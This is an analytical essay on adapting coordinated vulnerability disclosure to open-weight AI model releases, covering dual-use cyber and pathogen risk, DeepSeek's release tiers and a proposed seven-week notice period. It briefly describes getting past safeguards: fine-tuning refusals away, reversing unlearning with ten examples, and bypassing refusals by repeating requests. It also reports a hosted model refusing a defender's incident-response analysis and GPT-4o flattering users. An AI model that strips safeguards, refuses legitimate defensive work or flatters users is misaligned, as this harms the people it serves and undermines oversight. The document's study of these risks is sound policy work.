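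Publishing a vulnerability gives a vendor one thing to fix, whereas a good model can produce thousands, and maintainers already can't keep up. Landolt and colleagues found that defenders gained very little when attackers and defenders got a better model at the same time. The comparison therefore supports giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights, as coordinated disclosure does with a bug, rather than publishing them on the first day.

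The need for laboratory skill counts in favour of publishing the pathogen model, since it keeps many people from using the advice. But models may be starting to supply some of that skill. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that laboratory work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. This is weak evidence about what a novice could do, because answering questions is very different from growing a virus, but it is a reason not to rely for long on the table's row about laboratory skill.

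The possible harm is also much greater. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a publication's effect, good or bad, matters more when the misuse could do more damage. A pathogen can kill people who have no connection with the software or its users, so misjudging the other factors would do far more harm.

### What changes when the thing released is a model

If the photo viewer's vendor adds the missing check, every exploit for that flaw stops working on updated phones. But if someone has published the model that found the flaw, people with copies on their own computers can keep using it to find flaws in other programs, and no patch can take that ability away.

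A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but users can undo this with further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge often hide it without removing it. Researchers defeated some of the best methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

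The developer has a better chance to reduce the risk earlier, when it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats and make that knowledge harder to restore. One method needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. But results vary, and one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss didn't work. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

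Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking ability, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. If it can't, filtering will help least with the bug-finding model and most with the pathogen model, which has no equivalent of a patch.

Published weights also can't be recalled. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A published exploit can't be recalled either, but it becomes less useful as people install the patch. Copies of a model keep their abilities, and people can make them more capable. The danger they add falls only as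 defences get stronger or as better models become just as easy to get.

The person who finds a flaw and the developer of a model also have different interests. Whoever finds the photo viewer's flaw is usually an outsider, and can threaten to publish it if the vendor does nothing. A developer that withholds a model is holding back its own product. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm to society and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears itself. Suppose publishing the weights would add 10 to profit and 50 to harm. A laboratory that bears a tenth of the harm would gain 10 and lose 5, so it would publish. It would withhold the weights only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm.

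The slow vendor in Arora and colleagues' model has much the same motive, but a disclosure deadline threatens it with losses if it delays. Outsiders have no similar threat to use against a developer that wants to release a model too soon. Releasing a similar model themselves only gives the developer less reason to wait, as in the GPT-2 dispute.

A deadline also pushes in the wrong direction for the most dangerous models, because its purpose in software is to end secrecy. Defenders can make good use of a fixed delay before a bug-finding model is published, but a model that could help create pathogens may be no safer to release after 90 days than on the first day, and restraint may need to be indefinite.

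Tse and colleagues suggest instead that release should depend on how the danger it would create compares with society's ability to absorb it. That ability improves if, for example, companies that make DNA to order check what customers order, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later. Tse's co-authors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Z.AI had security partners test its GLM-5.3 first, then gave other users hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. The condition is harder to check than a date, though, and a developer could use it to present a commercial decision as caution. A fixed date for reviewing the decision would make the developer explain it without forcing the developer to publish.

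### The master-key paper

Many offices and student residences have locks that open with either the occupant's own key or a master key for the whole building. In January 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, showed how anyone with one key and its lock could work out the master key. Each test with a modified key revealed a little more about the master's shape. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) reports that this took a metal file, fewer than ten blank keys and typically fewer than fifty tests, and left no evidence. Blaze knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except replacing the master-keyed system.

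Blaze began much as a software researcher would. He finished the work in autumn 2002 and quietly sent the details to people in the lock trade, the police and the security profession. But no vendor could issue a patch for locks already in doors, so there would be no clear point at which to end the secrecy. It ended when someone leaked a draft onto the internet and AT&T decided that secrecy was no longer possible. Schwartz (2003) noted in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, a New York Times report, that most of the locks would have to be changed mechanically, one at a time.

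Blaze (2003) recalled in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that most of the furious locksmiths who wrote to him called him both a moron, because everyone already knew the method, and irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. The two complaints are easier to reconcile if they concern different people. An instructor at the lock company Schlage told Schwartz that he taught the technique to locksmiths. Marc Weber Tobias, a consultant to the police, replied that security managers had never heard of it. Tobias gave the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key. The teenager was in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, able to follow the method but unlikely to have invented it.

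The dispute was partly about who should judge the risk. Sassaman (2003), in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, explained that people in physical security mostly thought users were not the best judges of the threats they faced. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, took the opposite view. He argued that customers had been buying flawed systems for over a century because nobody told them about the flaw, while makers of resistant locks found few buyers. Criminals already knew about the flaw. In 1994 a thief made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stole A$1.5 million in jewels.

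Schneier is right about people choosing new locks, who could now ask for a resistant design or do without master keys. Even they might not have bothered. The Schlage instructor said that builders were often told to take a cheaper route, although protective measures would add only 1% or 2% to the cost of each door. A university with thousands of old locks was in a worse position, because its students could read how to open every room and it faced a large bill before it could stop them. Computer security researchers who say that users should have the facts and decide for themselves are usually thinking of users who can install a patch within a week. We can't tell from one theft how many criminals already knew the method, so it is hard to say whether publication prevented more burglaries than it caused.

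### The security case for publishing weights

Schneier was drawing on a long record of failed secrecy. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy had stolen the design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) explains that security researchers came to agree because people who rely on a hidden design feel safer than they are and lose the help of outsiders who would have found its flaws.

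Hall and colleagues give the example of "anonymised" data. AOL and Netflix published records of what people had searched for or watched, with the names removed, and researchers then showed how to identify some of them. Experts had voiced doubts for years, but companies became more careful only after seeing working attacks. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to accept this kind of scrutiny and to protect the people who provide it.

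Outsiders who have a model's weights can examine its inner workings, repeat one another's experiments on an identical copy, and attack it with the tools a criminal would use. A hosted service usually doesn't allow this work. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists the larger pool of testers as a benefit of open weights.

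This is a strong argument for letting outsiders study models, but many outsiders could do so without the weights being public. A developer can give selected researchers full access, although it then chooses its own critics. Kerckhoffs's principle is also about systems that protect something, such as a cipher, and publishing a cipher's design helps people find its flaws and strengthen it. A bug-finding model isn't what protects the photo viewer. Hall and colleagues don't claim that their principle requires disclosing every detail, and they note that security researchers generally prefer disclosure in stages.

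Hall and colleagues compare the misuse of AI with the misuse of encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Criminals use both, but the same functions protect journalists and dissidents, so security researchers have defended them. The comparison works fairly well for a bug-finding model, since vendors need the same ability that attackers want, but not for a pathogen model, because hardly anyone needs its most dangerous function for protection. Hall and colleagues accept that the judgement depends on context.

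Defenders may also need a model that nobody can withhold from them. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI's internal security tests broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Commey, commercial services refused because the requests contained real attack commands. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) names Anthropic's Opus as the model that refused, though Hugging Face hadn't identified the providers. The staff did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence away from outside companies.

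An approved account with fewer safeguards might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack. The company recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have their own vetted model ready. This incident is a good argument for having capable open-weight models, but a weaker argument for publishing the most capable ones, since an open model that was already available was sufficient.

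Many defenders couldn't run the largest open models anyway. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its Kimi K3, which a small hospital wouldn't have. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) expects open models to be most useful for narrower jobs, such as checking private code that a company can't send to an outside service. It also points out that users who stop paying a provider have to pay for computing, engineers and checking instead.

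Commey asks whom a developer delays by withholding a model. A government or a rich criminal group may steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a volunteer maintainer waits. Commey applies the earlier rediscovery formula to how often each group would find an equivalent model. The baseline rates are 0.95 times a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give the following results after one year.

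| Group | Chance of having an equivalent model if the developer withholds its own | Gain if the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders without early access | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other source | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

At these rates, publication helps opportunists most, then defenders, then the most capable attackers, so the decision depends on how much damage opportunists would do. The rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found that publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, keeping control of the model in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These figures aren't probabilities. Keeping control was best in 32% of combinations when the ranges of assumptions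 were wider, and in 8% when they were narrower.

Commey also tested what happens when people need time to start using a published model. In that case, immediate publication with safeguards did better than a head start only if defenders were ready to use the model before sophisticated attackers were.

The remaining argument, that a release adds little risk if people can already get a similar model, has some force, but only if attackers can use that model just as freely. OpenAI's test found that other open models, including DeepSeek R1 and an earlier Kimi, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b on laboratory knowledge, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied attackers very little. Matching a closed model's score doesn't show that a release is harmless, because the closed model's developer can still refuse requests and shut accounts.

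Small increases in risk also build up. If ten releases in a row each make misuse 5% more damaging than the one before, the total increase is about 63%, though no single release looks important. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose a policy for the whole field, and why Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Tse and colleagues would also match the amount of testing to what is already available, with only light checks for a model well behind the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, including outside audits, since its developer can't argue that attackers already have something just as good.

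## Could a disclosure norm bind developers who publish open weights?

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, set conditions for publishing those of future models. It will assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it will assign the model one of three levels, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

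| Level | How the model compares with others in that area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models of any kind | After tests with the safeguards off and approval by its ethics committee; it must also consider a staged release |
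| L3 | At or above the leading models of any kind | Only if its analysis finds a documented margin of safety |

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model as a hosted service doesn't extend to releasing its weights, and that DeepSeek hasn't announced that it is withholding any particular model. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's management and teams. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so most of the hard cases will probably fall at L2, where that committee makes the final decision.

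DeepSeek has shown that an open-weight developer can restrain itself on paper. Such restraint would become a norm only if other developers expected it of one another and had some reason to comply.

### The supports, one by one

In software, several arrangements make it easier for finders to wait and harder for vendors to stall. Some have an equivalent for open weights.

| Support | What it does in software | Nearest equivalent for open weights |
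|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Makes the vendor hurry | No close counterpart |
| Coordinator | Passes reports to those who can act | Proposed; governments and others already test some models |
| Public credit | Rewards a finder who waited | Mostly rewards whoever publishes first |
| Payment | Rewards private reports | Income from hosted access during the wait |
| Legal safety | Protects the finder from the vendor | Proposed |
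| Disapproval by peers | Costs a professional work and friends | Weak, but growing |

A disclosure deadline for software sets the latest date on which a vulnerability's details will be published. Restraining a developer who is about to publish a dangerous model would require an earliest release date, which outsiders cannot easily enforce. In the GPT-2 dispute, people who published copies of the model only gave OpenAI less reason to wait.

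The desire for public credit also discourages developers from delaying a release. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Its competitor Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back for 90 days, Moonshot would have overtaken it before the release. A coordinator could record the date and results of a developer's tests and release them with the weights, so that the developer could prove what it had and when. But people choosing a model to download probably care more about what is available now.

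Paying developers to hold back dangerous models would reward them for training such models. It makes more sense to pay for defenders' work during the wait, for instance by buying them hosted access. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four employees of Comcast, the American telecommunications company, argue that securing critical infrastructure against new models serves the public. They point out that governments have sometimes paid for large-scale software repairs, and they expect that early access to AI models will need similar help.

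Developers face a different legal problem from the one finders faced, because a court or regulator might later use a developer's report of a dangerous ability against it. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a safe harbour for open-weight developers. If that protection depended on testing the model and giving notice, even a developer with no interest in the norm would have a reason to follow it. But an American safe harbour would do less for Chinese companies, which make most of the capable open-weight models (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

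Peers can disapprove of a developer only if they agree on what it should have done. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for only 3.6% of them, about 31, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, so a company that published none hardly stood out. Z.ai had no published safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

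Criticism from American laboratories may not help much, because they sell closed models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that he thinks many of the laboratories' safety concerns are sincere, but that cheap open models also threaten their business. Criticism from another open-weight developer would be harder to dismiss. DeepSeek now has a published standard that others can cite, and Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced ability to attack computers. If these three companies keep to these practices, a competitor that doesn't will look worse than Z.ai did in June.

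### Warning someone before release

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early-warning system modelled loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and developed through interviews with 66 experts. A finder (the developer, a hired tester, an independent researcher or a government evaluator) reports a model's dangerous ability to a coordinator. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to defenders, such as government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. This gives the defenders as long as possible to prepare before the public hears about the ability.

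Advance warning helps defenders only while attackers either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. Publishing the weights usually ends both conditions on the same day, so the warning has to come well before release. Testing sometimes happens too late for that. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute planned to run its standard cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. The results could still help defenders, but they couldn't affect the decision to publish.

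Choosing a coordinator is difficult. IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a shorter version of the proposal, recommends that Congress give the job to the Bureau of Industry and Security and require developers to report to it. The bureau was behind the private letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, whereas CERT/CC had no power over the people who sent it reports. A developer might tell the bureau as little as it can, since the bureau could use the report to restrict the model. A Chinese developer has even less reason to volunteer anything to the bureau, but DeepSeek did commission a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI, to assess one of its models independently, and the results came out in November. Several national coordinators that share warnings may be more realistic than a single one that everybody trusts.

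Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. One person might call a risk "high" at 10 expected deaths and another only at 1,000. Unclear rules could lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to report nothing because they aren't sure the law protects them.

Another objection is that warnings will lead to restrictions. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is a government that limits AI development and favours one kind of model over another. Having to give notice is a much smaller burden than needing a licence, but a coordinator that could extend the wait indefinitely would in effect be issuing licences. A fixed limit on the wait partly answers this objection.

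The Comcast authors worry that developers will play favourites. They want public rules on who gets early access, in what order, what recipients must do in return, who coordinates them and who sets the rules. Comcast runs communications networks, so it would have a good claim to early access under such rules, but outsiders could use the published rules to check whether that claim was fair.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have all developers of leading models stop certain work when tests find a sufficiently dangerous ability. This would remove the fear of losing to a competitor who carries on, a fear that remains under a system of warnings. But it requires developers to stop their own work because of something found in a competitor's model.

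### How much time is there?

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their system with a hypothetical model that can attack critical infrastructure. The US government and the developer use it to find flaws, and the infrastructure's owners patch them, so a similar model built by a hostile country a year later has little effect. In practice, defenders may get less than a year. AISI found that on short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on longer simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI describes this lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

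Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has made its own estimates. The table shows them alongside AISI's estimates and the 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated for defenders.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | In days | Compared with 168 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | 122 | 46 days short |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | 122 to 213 | 46 days short to 45 days over |
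| Epoch, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | 183 to 213 | 15 to 45 days over |

The May figure is an average for the months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

These measurements are rough. *How far behind are open models* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make the four months nearly eight. Interconnects points out that Epoch and CAISI test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, and warns that its results don't show how soon an open model will match Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's earlier tests had put the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag may still be shrinking.

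A cautious plan should therefore assume four months. A developer that then waited another seven weeks would give defenders slightly more than 168 days. The match is approximate, but it suggests that a delay of weeks could make a real difference, and an open-weight developer is more likely to accept a delay of weeks than one of a year.

The lag only helps defenders who have access to the closed models and whose requests those models don't refuse.

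### Seven weeks' notice

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained. It first tests the model with its external filters off and its refusals trained away, because someone is likely to remove them after release. If the model is weaker than the best published one in every dangerous area, the company can publish at once. If it is stronger in any of them, the company privately notifies a coordinator and waits seven weeks. The table shows what happens with two such models, both reported on Monday 1 March 2027.

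| Date | A model that finds software flaws | A model that helps make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company reports that it matches a closed model released on 1 November 2026 | The company reports that it helps novices more than any published model does |
| First week | Maintainers and operators of critical systems get hosted access | Government scientists check the finding; only vetted laboratories get hosted access |
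| Up to 19 April | Vendors find flaws, write patches and ship them | DNA companies strengthen their checks on orders; health agencies look for gaps in their defences |
| 19 April | The company publishes the weights, a weaker version, or a reason for delay | The company publishes a version without the dangerous knowledge, or a reason for delay |

Defenders who have used the closed cyber model since November will have had it for 169 days when the weights come out on 19 April. Those who had no access until March will have had it for 49 days. Suppose the photo viewer's vendor is in the second group, finds its missing check and ships a patch on 15 March. If 11% of users install the patch each week, as in Landolt and colleagues' game, waiting until 19 April to release the weights will have protected 55% of the vendor's users, and the rest will still be exposed.

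Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do this with an older open-weight model while the new model is still on hold, so vendors should keep the time between publishing a fix and shipping it as short as possible.

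Some flaws will still be unpatched on 19 April. That can't be a sufficient reason for delay, because it would be true of nearly any date. The company should extend the wait only if the coordinator can identify critical systems that are likely to be safer within another few weeks. It should then publish the reason and a new date. It could also release the model in part, by publishing a smaller version or one that is less capable of attacks, as Alibaba and Tencent did.

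If another developer publishes an equally capable model on 20 March, holding this one back will protect very few people. The company should be free to publish early, but only after the coordinator has tested the other model. Otherwise the company could point to a weaker model and claim the danger was already public.

The pathogen model is harder to deal with from the first day. Governments and companies have no established way to share such warnings in biology, according to War on the Rocks, whereas cyber defenders have shared information for decades. The lag AISI measured in cyber can't be assumed to hold for biology, since AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities. However, The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too.

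Seven weeks may be enough to change some rules but not to build every defence. DNA companies typically compare orders with lists of known dangerous sequences. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented examples, a model designs proteins that work like those of a known pathogen but look different, so the checks miss them. Better checks would take research, and a vaccine would take longer. After the seven weeks, the model's developer would probably have to keep the full model on its own servers, give access only to vetted laboratories, and set a date to review that decision.

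The company might still publish a version trained without the dangerous biological material, but that would mean repeating much of the training. Testing partway through and changing the training data then would be cheaper, and it would give the coordinator more notice. No matter when it reports, the company should name the area of danger in its public reason for delay but not describe the tests in detail, because attackers could learn from the details.

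DeepSeek's policy already contains several parts of this procedure. It provides for tests without safeguards, may lead to a staged release, and commits the company to publishing its reasons for each release. 程's account mentions neither private notice to an outside coordinator nor a fixed period for defenders to prepare. The company could add both and still keep the final decision, as people who found software vulnerabilities did when they began to use CERT/CC.

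### Who could defect?

A large company that breaks the norm gets the attention that comes with releasing the best open model, but it might lose business customers and the goodwill of governments. A coordinator could also stop sending it early warnings about other companies' models, much as security companies can leave out a competitor that breaks embargoes. Governments might restrict what it can buy, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain points in the supply chain.

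A small team usually can't afford to train a model that rivals the leading ones. It is more likely to take a published model and train it further, perhaps to make it better at hacking. Such a team may want jobs or academic credit, so disapproval could influence it, but it may not have the money or skill to test whether its model is dangerous. A coordinator that offered free tests would make it much easier for the team to comply with the norm.

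An anonymous uploader has little to lose by breaking a disclosure norm. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download. This is partly why defenders in the seven-week procedure get hosted access, which lets them use the model without receiving a file that one of them could leak.

Removing safeguards from a published model takes even less work. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating its requests. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, so there were no safeguards to remove. A norm is unlikely to stop everyone who wants to remove safeguards, but a developer that has already tested its model without them has planned for their removal.

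Hosting platforms could make some breaches of the norm harder. Hugging Face eventually blocked GPT-4chan, and it lets uploaders require users to request access. O'Brien and colleagues list refusing to host or run a model as one way computing companies could enforce restrictions. A platform could ask for a test report before hosting a new model above a certain level of ability, and exempt the many small variations on old models. This would go further than GitHub's policy on exploits, which mainly restricts material used in an ongoing attack.

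Platforms may not want this role. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, defends open models, arguing that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Even if Hugging Face agreed with him, an uploader could use another site or a file-sharing network, so refusing to host a model would mainly reduce casual downloads and the uploader's publicity.

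A single defection can also do wider harm with open weights than with software bugs. Suppose ten finders each hold a different bug and each has a 95% chance of keeping the embargo. On average, 9.5 of the ten embargoes will hold, and a finder who publishes early exposes only the users of one product. If ten developers hold equally dangerous models and each has the same 95% chance of waiting, all ten will wait only about 60% of the time. Otherwise, at least one release will make the dangerous ability available to everybody. Software has the same problem when several people find the same flaw, as the failed embargo on Dirty Frag showed.

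In one respect, a disclosure norm would be easier to maintain among open-weight developers than among people who find software vulnerabilities, because few developers can build a leading model. Hedlin names four capable open-weight models, from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If only those four companies had to wait, and each had the same 95% chance of waiting, all four would wait in about 81% of cases. Four companies can also negotiate with one another, which thousands of scattered finders can't do.

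When one developer breaks the norm, others still have some reason to follow it. If one company publishes a model that can find simple flaws, a competitor still has reason to withhold a model that can break into a whole network.
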